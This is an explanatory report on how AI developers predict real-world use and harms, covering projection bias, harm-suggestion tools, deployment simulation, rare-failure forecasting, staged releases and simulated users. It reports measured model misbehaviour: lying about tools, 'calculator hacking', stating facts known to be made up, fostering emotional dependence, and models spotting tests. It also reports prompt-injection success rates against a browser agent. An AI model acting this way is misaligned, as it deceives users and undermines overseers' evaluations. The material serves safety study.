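Now suppose she has hardly used the feature and her own rating could be anything from 40 to 80. The same correction gives anything from 40 to 57, so she can't tell how much to subtract. Nobody does this sum in their head, but the managers faced a similar problem when they asked themselves whether their own taste had influenced a prediction.

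The bias grew, which an inability to correct predictions would not explain. To account for the increase, Herzog and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's argument that trying to suppress a thought can keep it in mind. A manager with a vague opinion may keep checking whether it is influencing their prediction, and so think about it more than if they had not tried to suppress it.

Part of the evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment. In the headset study, managers reported afterwards whether they had tried to suppress their opinion. Uncertain managers who noticed that they were projecting may have tried harder to stop, which would make suppression look harmful even if it wasn't.

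The recommended remedy is to set aside strong preferences and not worry about suppressing weak ones. Marketers who followed this advice made prediction errors more than 50% smaller, according to the Keller Center report. The smaller errors are stronger evidence than a drop in projection alone, because they show that the marketers weren't discarding useful information about customers along with their own tastes.

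The American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect* points out that preferences tend to be vague when a product or technology is new. AI developers often predict how people will react to new features, so "ignore what you would want" could be bad advice for many of their forecasts. The health team might have firm views on how long an answer should be but no settled opinion on whether a chatbot should remember someone's illnesses. Before a forecast, each member could rate how certain they are of their own preference and try to set it aside only if they are sure.

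Data may not help a team that skips this step. In the last two studies, marketers relied more on market research when it agreed with their own preferences and tended to ignore it otherwise. A developer who dislikes long answers could similarly accept a survey showing that users want short ones, but find fault with the sample if it showed that they want long ones. A team could guard against this by deciding how much weight to give a survey before anyone sees the result.

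All of this work concerned consumer products, and the managers were predicting what people would like. A forecast of use also has to allow for what people know, which experts can misjudge because of the expert blind spot. Pamela Hinds tried techniques meant to stop experts underestimating how long beginners need to learn a task, but they did not help much. She suggested that people with intermediate expertise might predict better. If so, a company could better estimate how long users will need to learn a feature by asking an employee who joined three months ago as well as the engineer who built it.

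### Software that suggests harms

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) instead built a tool that suggests uses and harms to people making AI applications. In an early study, they talked to ten people at Google who wrote instructions for language models. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about possible harms while writing them.

Farsight runs inside the program where someone writes those instructions. It uses an embedding of the instructions to find news reports of similar applications that went wrong. A language model then suggests possible uses, including high-stakes ones and misuses. For each use, it suggests who might be affected and how each of them might be harmed. The suggestions appear as a tree of boxes that the builder can edit or add to.

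Some of Farsight's suggestions surprised people. For an application that detects toxic text, the suggestions included that an HR department might use it to screen job applicants and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. Another was that online moderators might use it. One participant connected this with the recruiting idea and realised that moderators could get death threats from people whose posts they removed.

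To test the tool, Wang and colleagues asked 42 people at Google to list possible harms of an email summariser without help. Participants then considered the toxic-text detector with one of three aids, each given to 14 people: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a document that combined a Microsoft exercise with a list of types of harm. Finally, they all listed harms of an article summariser, again without help.

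People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on the last task than on the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.0 more. The document made almost no difference. At first, most participants looked for harms by starting from ways the model could fail, but after using Farsight more of them started from who would use the application and for what. One said their earlier approach had come from "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective".

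The effects are large for a short exercise, but the last task came soon after participants used the tool, so the study doesn't show whether the habit lasts. Even with the tool, participants most often said that the hardest part was imagining how different people would use the technology. One realised that they had been thinking from a very American point of view and had not considered that a government might use the application to monitor their phone.

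Listing more harms is a different skill from estimating how often each will happen. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms collected in the study, without knowing which tool, if any, had helped to produce each one. The average ratings didn't change significantly after people used Farsight. But the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the study could have missed a real change in either direction.

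The raters were also guessing how likely each harm was. Checking those likelihoods would require records of real use, and the participants gave no percentages to check. Imagining harms could even have made participants less accurate about how common those harms are, since Krueger and Clement cite experiments in which imagining an event changed how probable it seemed.

A longer list would still help the health team. If the software suggested that patients might leave out a medicine they are embarrassed about, the team could test for it. But suppose one patient in three does this and the team guesses one in a hundred. The team would then write 5 such prompts out of 500, when about 167 would match real use. A tool like Farsight can lead the team to include such prompts, but it gives them no basis for deciding how many.

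The language model's suggestions may also reflect a skewed picture of users. Checklists written by people have a similar weakness. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* argues that they tend to be too general and can narrow the range of harms that people consider, because their writers' assumptions go unnoticed. The paper gives the example of software for judging whether product reviews are positive, which people later used to predict suicidal intent. A checklist for a review-sorting tool would probably not have included that use.

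The same paper examined the impact statements in 35 AI research papers from 2020. Many of the statements attributed harm only to malicious users or careless engineers, and some confidently stated that there would be no harm. The paper recommends consulting people whom the technology might affect and working with experts from other fields, such as social workers.

### Testers who differ from the developers

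Recruiting such people as testers can help because they may use the model in ways that developers would have to imagine. Suppose 1 in 100 of a company's employees would think of asking a health chatbot for help with a letter to an insurer. If thirty employees test it freely, the chance that at least one tries this is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If the company instead recruits thirty people from a group in which 1 in 10 would ask, the chance is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

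This works only if the new testers differ from the staff in the relevant habit. For example, adding female programmers would do little to correct a forecast of how much people use Claude Code, because Anthropic found only a small difference between men and women in similar occupations. For the insurer's letter, the company needs people who have had a claim refused, even if they otherwise resemble its engineers.

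A mixed team is a poor way to estimate how common something is. If 90% of staff and 40% of users would list all their medicines, a team with equal numbers of staff and users would produce a figure of 65%, which is 25 points too high. The figure depends on how many of each the company hired. An accurate estimate requires a sample that resembles the users, and a red team chosen for its unusual ideas does not resemble them.

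The evidence that diverse teams predict use better is mostly indirect. Hattula suggests that making decisions in groups with varied views could reduce the influence of personal preferences, but the experiments with managers did not test this. The 97 students are a reason for caution, because they hardly changed their estimates after hearing from one person who disagreed. Engineers who meet a tester with different habits may decide that the tester is the unusual one.

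Averaging people's estimates doesn't require changing anyone's mind. In that experiment, the estimates from an equal mix of students who agreed with the statement and students who disagreed would have averaged about 55%. A company could collect everyone's estimates separately before the team discusses them, which would also stop the most confident engineer from setting the number. Someone still has to act on the result, and managers did not act when testers disliked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

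### Asking about people they know

A company can get some of the benefit of a more varied team by asking its existing staff "Of the people you know, how many would do this?" instead of "Would you do this?" or "How many users will do this?" Galesic and colleagues found that people's estimates for the whole country closely followed what they reported about their own social circles.

In a study published in 2018, Galesic and colleagues asked American voters about their own voting intentions and those of their friends, family and acquaintances. The answers about other people predicted the 2016 presidential election better than the voters' own intentions did. Each respondent was in effect reporting on many people, including some who would never have answered a survey.

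Those respondents came from all over the country, but a company's developers do not. Suppose that 90% of developers would list all their medicines, compared with 60% of their friends and relatives and 40% of users. Asking developers about themselves would overestimate the figure for users by 50 points, and asking them about their friends and relatives would overestimate it by 20.

The question also works badly for things people keep to themselves. Most of us have some idea how our relatives vote, but may not know that one of them talks to a chatbot every night because they are lonely. Some OpenAI employees knew of friends and relatives who had struggled, but an estimate based on such cases would leave out everyone who kept quiet.

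The wording needs care too, because participants in the earlier study by Galesic and colleagues tended to underestimate whichever group the question named. A company could ask half its staff what percentage of the people they know would list every medicine, and the other half what percentage would leave one out. If the two answers add up to 70% instead of 100%, the staff have forgotten some of the people they know. It would help if they first wrote down the names of ten people who don't work in AI, then answered for each one. A developer who can't answer for her father could call him and ask what medicines he takes.

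## How well do past usage logs predict what a new model will meet?

A company with a popular chatbot can replay recent user conversations through its next model instead of relying on its staff's idea of a typical user. OpenAI tested this method, called deployment simulation, on three GPT-5 releases, and its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Changes in what people asked seem to explain little of the largest errors. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

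### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Use software to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
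4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the automated graders, and record how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Staff who write their own test prompts have to guess what people will ask, how often, and in what words. A random sample of real messages replaces all three guesses. If 2% of messages to the health chatbot concern doses, about 2% of the sample will too, and those messages will leave out the medicines that real patients leave out. Staff no longer have to assume that users resemble them, though they still have to assume that next month's users will ask roughly what last month's did. The study even leaves out conversations by OpenAI's own employees.

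Staff still decide what to count. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, lying about tools, and encouraging emotional dependence, but did not list flattery by name. According to OpenAI, the search in step three looked only for new kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, so it could have missed a new kind of harm from well-meant but bad advice.

The new model also writes only one reply, in a conversation that the old model helped shape. If a more flattering model would keep people talking for two hours, the simulation won't show where those conversations lead. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but the estimates didn't meaningfully improve.

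Real messages are also useful because they don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the examples in every group of traditional tests. It mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

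### What the forecasts got right

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered a forecast before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a new one in April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

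One test compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", hard cases the company picks from real conversations. Each method was used to predict whether the rates of nine kinds of forbidden content would rise or fall with a new release. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%).

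Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts involved extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the results showed no change in either direction. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2, and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted all three directions correctly but underestimated the last rise.

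The simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts was smaller when the researchers also counted cases where the rate had hardly changed. The simulation was then right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the challenging prompts. The 92% accuracy therefore applies when a large change is coming, which a company can't know before the release.

Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour and all three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where an error by a factor of two counts the same for rare and common behaviours. But some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the old rates from GPT-5.2.

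The individual forecasts are more informative. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts the model knew to be made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
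| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A team with only last year's rates, or its own experience of the old model, would have had no reason to expect the increase.

The forecast in GPT-5.4's system card was about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 outputs. In the study, the graders found 63.4 after the release. The revised forecast from April was 36.5, so the improved simulation was less accurate for harassment.

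### Why assuming no change did as well

The simplest forecast is that each behaviour will occur at the same rate as with the previous model. Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this forecast. They scored each forecast by how surprising the actual number of failures would be if the forecast were true. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

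Making up facts was the most common misbehaviour, so it weighed heavily in the score. Its old rate of 267.7 was much closer to the actual rate of 322.3 than the simulation's forecast of 127.2 was. Without this behaviour, the simulation would have been more accurate on average. The researchers had at first copied the old rate down as 74, which made the simulation look better than it was, and they corrected the mistake after seeing the results.

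The simulation gave a more accurate rate than past usage logs for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Past logs predict well when rates change little. Every simulation adds some error of its own, so if nothing has changed, its forecast is worse than one that reuses the old rate.

On average, replaying the conversations added little to counting what had already gone wrong in them. This doesn't count against usage logs, because last month's rates come from the same logs. A company could use both methods, keeping last month's rate unless the simulation shows a large change, but the study didn't test that combination.

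### Did the users change, or the test?

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does a sum in its browser tool while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Either people started asking GPT-5.4 for different things, or GPT-5.4 behaved differently in the simulation than in the live product.

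Williams and colleagues separated these explanations by running the simulation again after the release, this time on conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ actual rate)

The first ratio compares simulations of the same model on old and new conversations, with the setting unchanged. The second compares the simulation on new conversations with live use, so only the setting differs. For example, if the simulated rate is 20 on old conversations and 25 on new ones, and the actual rate is 50, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.5. The forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5, mostly because of the setting. The two errors can also cancel out. If the three rates were 30, 20 and 30, the forecast would equal the actual rate, although the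 ratios would differ from 1 by a factor of 1.5 in opposite directions.

For GPT-5.4, differences between the researchers' setup and the live product accounted for most of the largest errors. If the researchers had reproduced the live product perfectly, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed.

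Differences between what GPT-5.2's users and GPT-5.4's users wrote threw off the forecast for any of the 20 behaviours by at most a factor of 2.5. This is the study's most useful number for judging forecasts about users. Some of that error may have nothing to do with users, because the old conversations also contain GPT-5.2's replies.

The limit applies only to a short period, though. The GPT-5.4 conversations date from the second and third weeks after its release, when people had hardly had time to adapt to it. The typical behaviour's rate varied more over a single model's life than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to its models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations, instead of spreading the sample over a longer period.

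OpenAI has used the method for later models but has not always been able to check the forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the simulation "still experimental" and estimates that about 56 replies per 100,000 would break the harassment policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed the simulation so much by July that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the actual rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI forecast only 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, yet it found no significant difference from GPT-5.5 in this category. Most of the drop from 56 must therefore come from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment.

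The GPT-5.6 forecast has a better design because OpenAI compares simulations of the new and old models, so a flaw in the setting should affect both and largely cancel out. When the company simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the typical error from the setting was a factor of 1.2. OpenAI used this method to predict that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

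### New versions and new abilities

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product, released over about four months. People mostly kept using it as before, so a random sample of one month's messages predicted the next month's well. A developer at such a company has little reason to start from their own habits when predicting what people will ask.

But suppose the health chatbot gains the ability to book appointments. Only 1 in 1,000 messages to the old version were booking requests, since most people knew it couldn't book. Once it can, that might rise to 1 in 20. If the new model gets 1% of bookings wrong, replaying the old messages would give a forecast of 1 wrong booking per 100,000 messages, when the actual rate would be 50. The forecast would be 50 times too low even though the simulation measured the model's failure rate correctly.

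Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works after such a jump in a model's abilities. World events, new connections to other software and the time of year can also change what people ask. Developers might not notice any of these problems before the release, because the simulated conversations would still look realistic.

Agents raise a further difficulty because they act through tools. If an unreleased model replays a request to delete old files, it must not delete real files. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier responses, and read-only access to some services. Another model then tried to tell the real conversations from the simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of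 the time. When the simulator had all these resources, the figure was 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

The 120,000 conversations in this experiment came from OpenAI employees using Codex. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Employees' tasks are the right sample for predicting how a model will behave inside the company, but using them to predict how it will behave with customers would again assume that users resemble staff. The GPT-5.5 card warns against treating results of this kind as a direct measure of safety outside OpenAI.

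### Can outsiders use public conversations?

OpenAI doesn't share its logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat's makers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and published the conversations with the users' consent. The researchers had each of the three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

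Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. If a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical estimate from WildChat would be about 24 if too high or 4 if too low, and one from OpenAI's conversations about 18 or 6. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

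This result is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old and involved much weaker models. It suggests that the kinds of chat that lead to problems change fairly slowly. Outside researchers also have no record of last month's failures, so they learn something new even from a rough estimate.

WildChat may be more useful to OpenAI than to its competitors, because it records conversations with OpenAI's models. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without the reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, although this difference could be due to chance.

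### Failures too rare for any sample

A sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

If a failure occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, a company would need to log about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with a billion conversations a day would have about a hundred such failures daily.

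Finding one case would not show how common the failure is, either. One failure in a million conversations is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000. Williams and colleagues assumed they would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They found no new kind, but that is little evidence against kinds that occur in fewer than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

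One proposal is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. If a company replays a certain kind of conversation a thousand times as often as it occurs in the logs, it can count each failure as a thousandth of one. This works only if the company knows which conversations are risky and its logs contain some.

Another approach is to measure how close the model comes to failing. A single reply either goes wrong or doesn't, so a test with no failures seems to show only that failures are uncommon. But the same prompt can get a different reply each time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful reply, then look at the prompts with the highest probabilities. As the number of prompts grows, the highest probability tends to rise in a regular way:

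−log(highest probability) ≈ C × (number of prompts)^(−k)

Here C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The tenfold increase in prompts has cut the number of zeros from six to four, or by a third. If each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The team can therefore predict, without having seen a harmful reply, that some user will probably get one.

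Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, since with a forecast of 1 in 1,000, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical prompts.

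The forecasts never covered more than a thousand times as many prompts as had been tested. The same language model was also instructed to write both the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts. The method therefore tests what happens when many more people ask the same sort of thing, but not when they ask something else.

Measuring a probability as small as 1 in 10,000 may take tens of thousands of replies to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If that version gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to give those replies, the real risk is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. This took a tenth to a twentieth as many replies as sampling the real model directly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*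 (2026) takes a similar approach for agents, and notes that even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times if a billion people ran agents continuously.

With these more efficient estimates, Angell and colleagues could study how much wording matters. They had a language model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rephrasing alone could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A red-teamer who tests a dangerous request once may therefore learn very little about the risk when thousands of other people phrase it their own way. The experiments used fairly small models and single messages rather than long conversations.

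*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies a more basic limit on the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Its example is a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. If those prompts are unlike the rest, the riskiest prompts in the test provide no evidence of them, and the forecast will be far too low however well the formula fits.

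Schwarzer and Niekum used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its risk on ordinary prompts better predicts its risk on rare ones. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low before training and within a factor of two afterwards. The training uses a larger set of prompts that includes some of the rare ones, so somebody must first find those prompts in a log or think of them.

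## What can a developer do when no usage logs exist yet?

Before anyone outside the company has used a product, developers can release it to a small group, pay members of the public to try it, or simulate users with a language model. A small release can reveal uses that no employee had thought of, but early users are seldom typical, and to correct for that, developers have to guess who will use the product later. Paid trials are useful for finding out how a product fails when ordinary people use it. Simulated users cost the least, but they tend to be more cooperative and better informed than real ones.

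### Why new products leave so much to guess

When a product is new, developers have no usage records to consult in place of their own habits, and the only people with any experience of the product are the colleagues who built it.

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing a browser extension that lets Claude click buttons and fill in forms. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, employees had used early versions to manage calendars, schedule meetings, draft emails, handle expense reports and test website features. A forecast based on these uses would have included a lot of office work. Anthropic didn't rely on its employees' uses. It wrote that internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the malicious content they encounter.

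New features in existing products, such as booking appointments through the health chatbot, also start without usage logs. The health team could ask a clinic how many of its phone calls are about bookings, and how many of those callers want to cancel. People may use a chatbot differently from a telephone, but the clinic's records would be better evidence than the habits of six employees.

### Starting with a small group

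In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first and widens access as results come in. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way in 2020, starting with a private beta. It reviewed what customers planned to build, capped how much text they could process, and tested riskier uses with a few customers before allowing those uses more widely.

Even a small release can reveal a lot about use. Suppose 1 in 200 people would ask a new assistant to contest a parking fine. The chance that at least one of six employees would think of it is about 3%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 early users would is over 99%. Rare harms are harder to find because a group of this size may not include any cases.

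OpenAI used a pilot to test its assumption that limiting the length of GPT-3's output would hinder propagandists. It studied long-form writing with a small number of customers and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its policies. Staff came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can draw attention to misleading material that already exists.

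The pilot gave OpenAI a reason to drop a rule that was inconvenient for honest customers. It is weaker evidence about propagandists, who would be unlikely to volunteer for a study monitored by OpenAI. OpenAI published no figures from the pilot, so outsiders can't tell how large an effect it could have missed.

### Conditions for letting more people in

A pilot is more likely to delay a bad release if the company decides in advance what result would stop the release. OpenAI ended GPT-3's waiting list after becoming more confident that it could detect misuse, but its account of the decision doesn't include a threshold.

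Anthropic was somewhat more specific about its browser extension. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a web page or an email. In 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic opened the extension to 1,000 subscribers and said it wanted these percentages "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it didn't give a specific threshold.

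The pilot also left out some of the uses Anthropic most needed to learn about. The company asked for testers whose computers weren't used for anything sensitive, blocked financial sites, and advised people to avoid legal and medical ones. These precautions were sensible, but they meant Anthropic could learn little from the pilot about what people would do on such sites.

Utah sets numerical conditions for companies whose AI renews prescriptions. For a company called Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors to check the first 250 requests before they go to a pharmacy, and the doctors must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. Doctors review the next 1,000 requests after they go to the pharmacy, with a threshold of 99%. The company then moves to monthly random samples.

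The AI passes the first stage if doctors disagree with it on at most four of 250 requests. If doctors would agree with it only 97% of the time in the long run, it would still pass about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, where it would have about 30 disagreements and the limit is nine.

A similar pilot by another company, Doctronic, shows why the definition of agreement matters. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company was still in the first phase after seven months. Doctors had agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, or 97% if a second doctor's approval also counts. Neither figure would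 meet Legion's threshold, but a company that had seen both could be tempted to choose the definition that gives the higher one.

Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that many people came back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. Testers who tried one prescription at a time would have missed this pattern. However, Pavelle gave no figure and has an interest in the product's success.

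The pilot's safety case also depends on who its users are. An outside red team found possible weaknesses, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* concludes that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. That may well be right, but it would be less reassuring if the service attracted more people who wanted to trick it. Legion's agreement thresholds don't address this, because they measure how well the AI handles the requests it gets, and those could change as more people join.

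*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state let Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of review by doctors. A first prescription involves more guesswork than a renewal because no doctor has already chosen the drug for that patient.

### Correcting for early adopters

Suppose a company tries out a general assistant with 1,000 people, of whom 80% are programmers. It expects programmers to make up only 20% of users eventually. In the pilot, 5% of the programmers and 30% of the others ask a health question. The overall figure is

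0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

The company can correct for the mix of people by keeping each group's rate and using the shares it expects later:

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%.

This is called reweighting, and it has the same effect as counting each programmer as a quarter of a person and each other person as four. The corrected figure is less precise because most of it depends on only 200 people. Chance alone could plausibly put it anywhere from about 20% to 30%. The uncorrected 10% has a margin of only about two points, but the company should still prefer the corrected figure, because the uncorrected one describes a group with too many programmers.

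Reweighting assumes that the non-programmers in the pilot resemble those who will come later. But a nurse who joins a waiting list for an AI product may be unusual among nurses. If 45% of later non-programmers ask health questions, the true figure across all users will be 37%. The company could also reweight by age or country, but no weighting can account for groups missing from the pilot, such as children.

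The expected mix can also reintroduce projection. The 20% is a forecast, and a team of programmers might have guessed 50% because they know so many other programmers, which would have made the corrected figure 17.5%. Reweighting also can't account for changes that come with popularity. Attackers have little reason to hide instructions on web pages for a product with 1,000 users, but much more reason for one with 100 million.

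### Paying members of the public

A company can recruit participants itself instead of relying on volunteers from a waiting list. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in under eight weeks and paid them £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total. They matched each group to the British population. They read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

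A trial like this would have shown the health team that its 350 complete questions were unrealistic, but it would have missed some of what patients leave out, because the participants were reading about an imaginary illness and had no medicines of their own that they were embarrassed to mention.

Recruited users can also find different problems than red-teamers do. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that used both groups. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel.

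Each task had three kinds of test. Model testing used fixed prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe for someone with coeliac disease. Red-teamers tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to recommend an ingredient the user was allergic to. In field testing, people imagined they wanted to plan a meal or a trip and chatted until they had what they needed. Trained annotators labelled the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

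NIST (2025) combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk, and published one example for each task.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. Judging by the field tests, a team that had used only the fixed prompts would have worried too little about the travel planner and too much about the meal planner.

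The television guide's overall risk score was higher in field testing than in red-teaming because field testers found it only moderately helpful, complete and satisfying. Red-teamers weren't asked about those qualities. When field testers were asked whether the guide had revealed spoilers, their answers produced a risk score of 0. When annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules, red-teaming produced the higher score for all three applications. The field test showed that the guide could disappoint users without revealing spoilers, but it didn't find more of what the red-teamers were looking for.

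These results cover one application per task and have no margins of error, so they don't establish a general pattern. NIST also chose the tasks, so the field testers could show what happens when someone plans a meal with a chatbot, but not how many people would want to. Each tester also had a "free play" session on a topic of their choice, but the instructions still told them to use it to learn about something. NIST expects larger field tests to show which people an application helps or harms, and how often.

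Some exercises recruit members of the public to attack a model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reviews several, including one with a Singaporean government agency, and argues that many countries could run them. These exercises can reveal new attacks, but they can't show how people will ordinarily use a model.

### Having a model play the user

A developer can simulate a user by giving a language model a description of a person and what that person wants. The model then chats with the product until the simulated user has finished. A company can run thousands of these conversations overnight, before any customer has seen the product.

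Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. They instructed it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language, write short messages and invent no symptoms. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while real participants did so less than 34.5% of the time. The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would do well in.

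Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using 165 customer-service tasks from a test called τ-bench. In each task, a customer wants something, such as a changed flight, and an AI agent has to make the right change in a database. The researchers had 451 people play the customers, then had 31 simulated users based on different models play the same customers.

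The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". Real customers wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for customers played by GPT-4o, and were polite about a third as often. The simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once.

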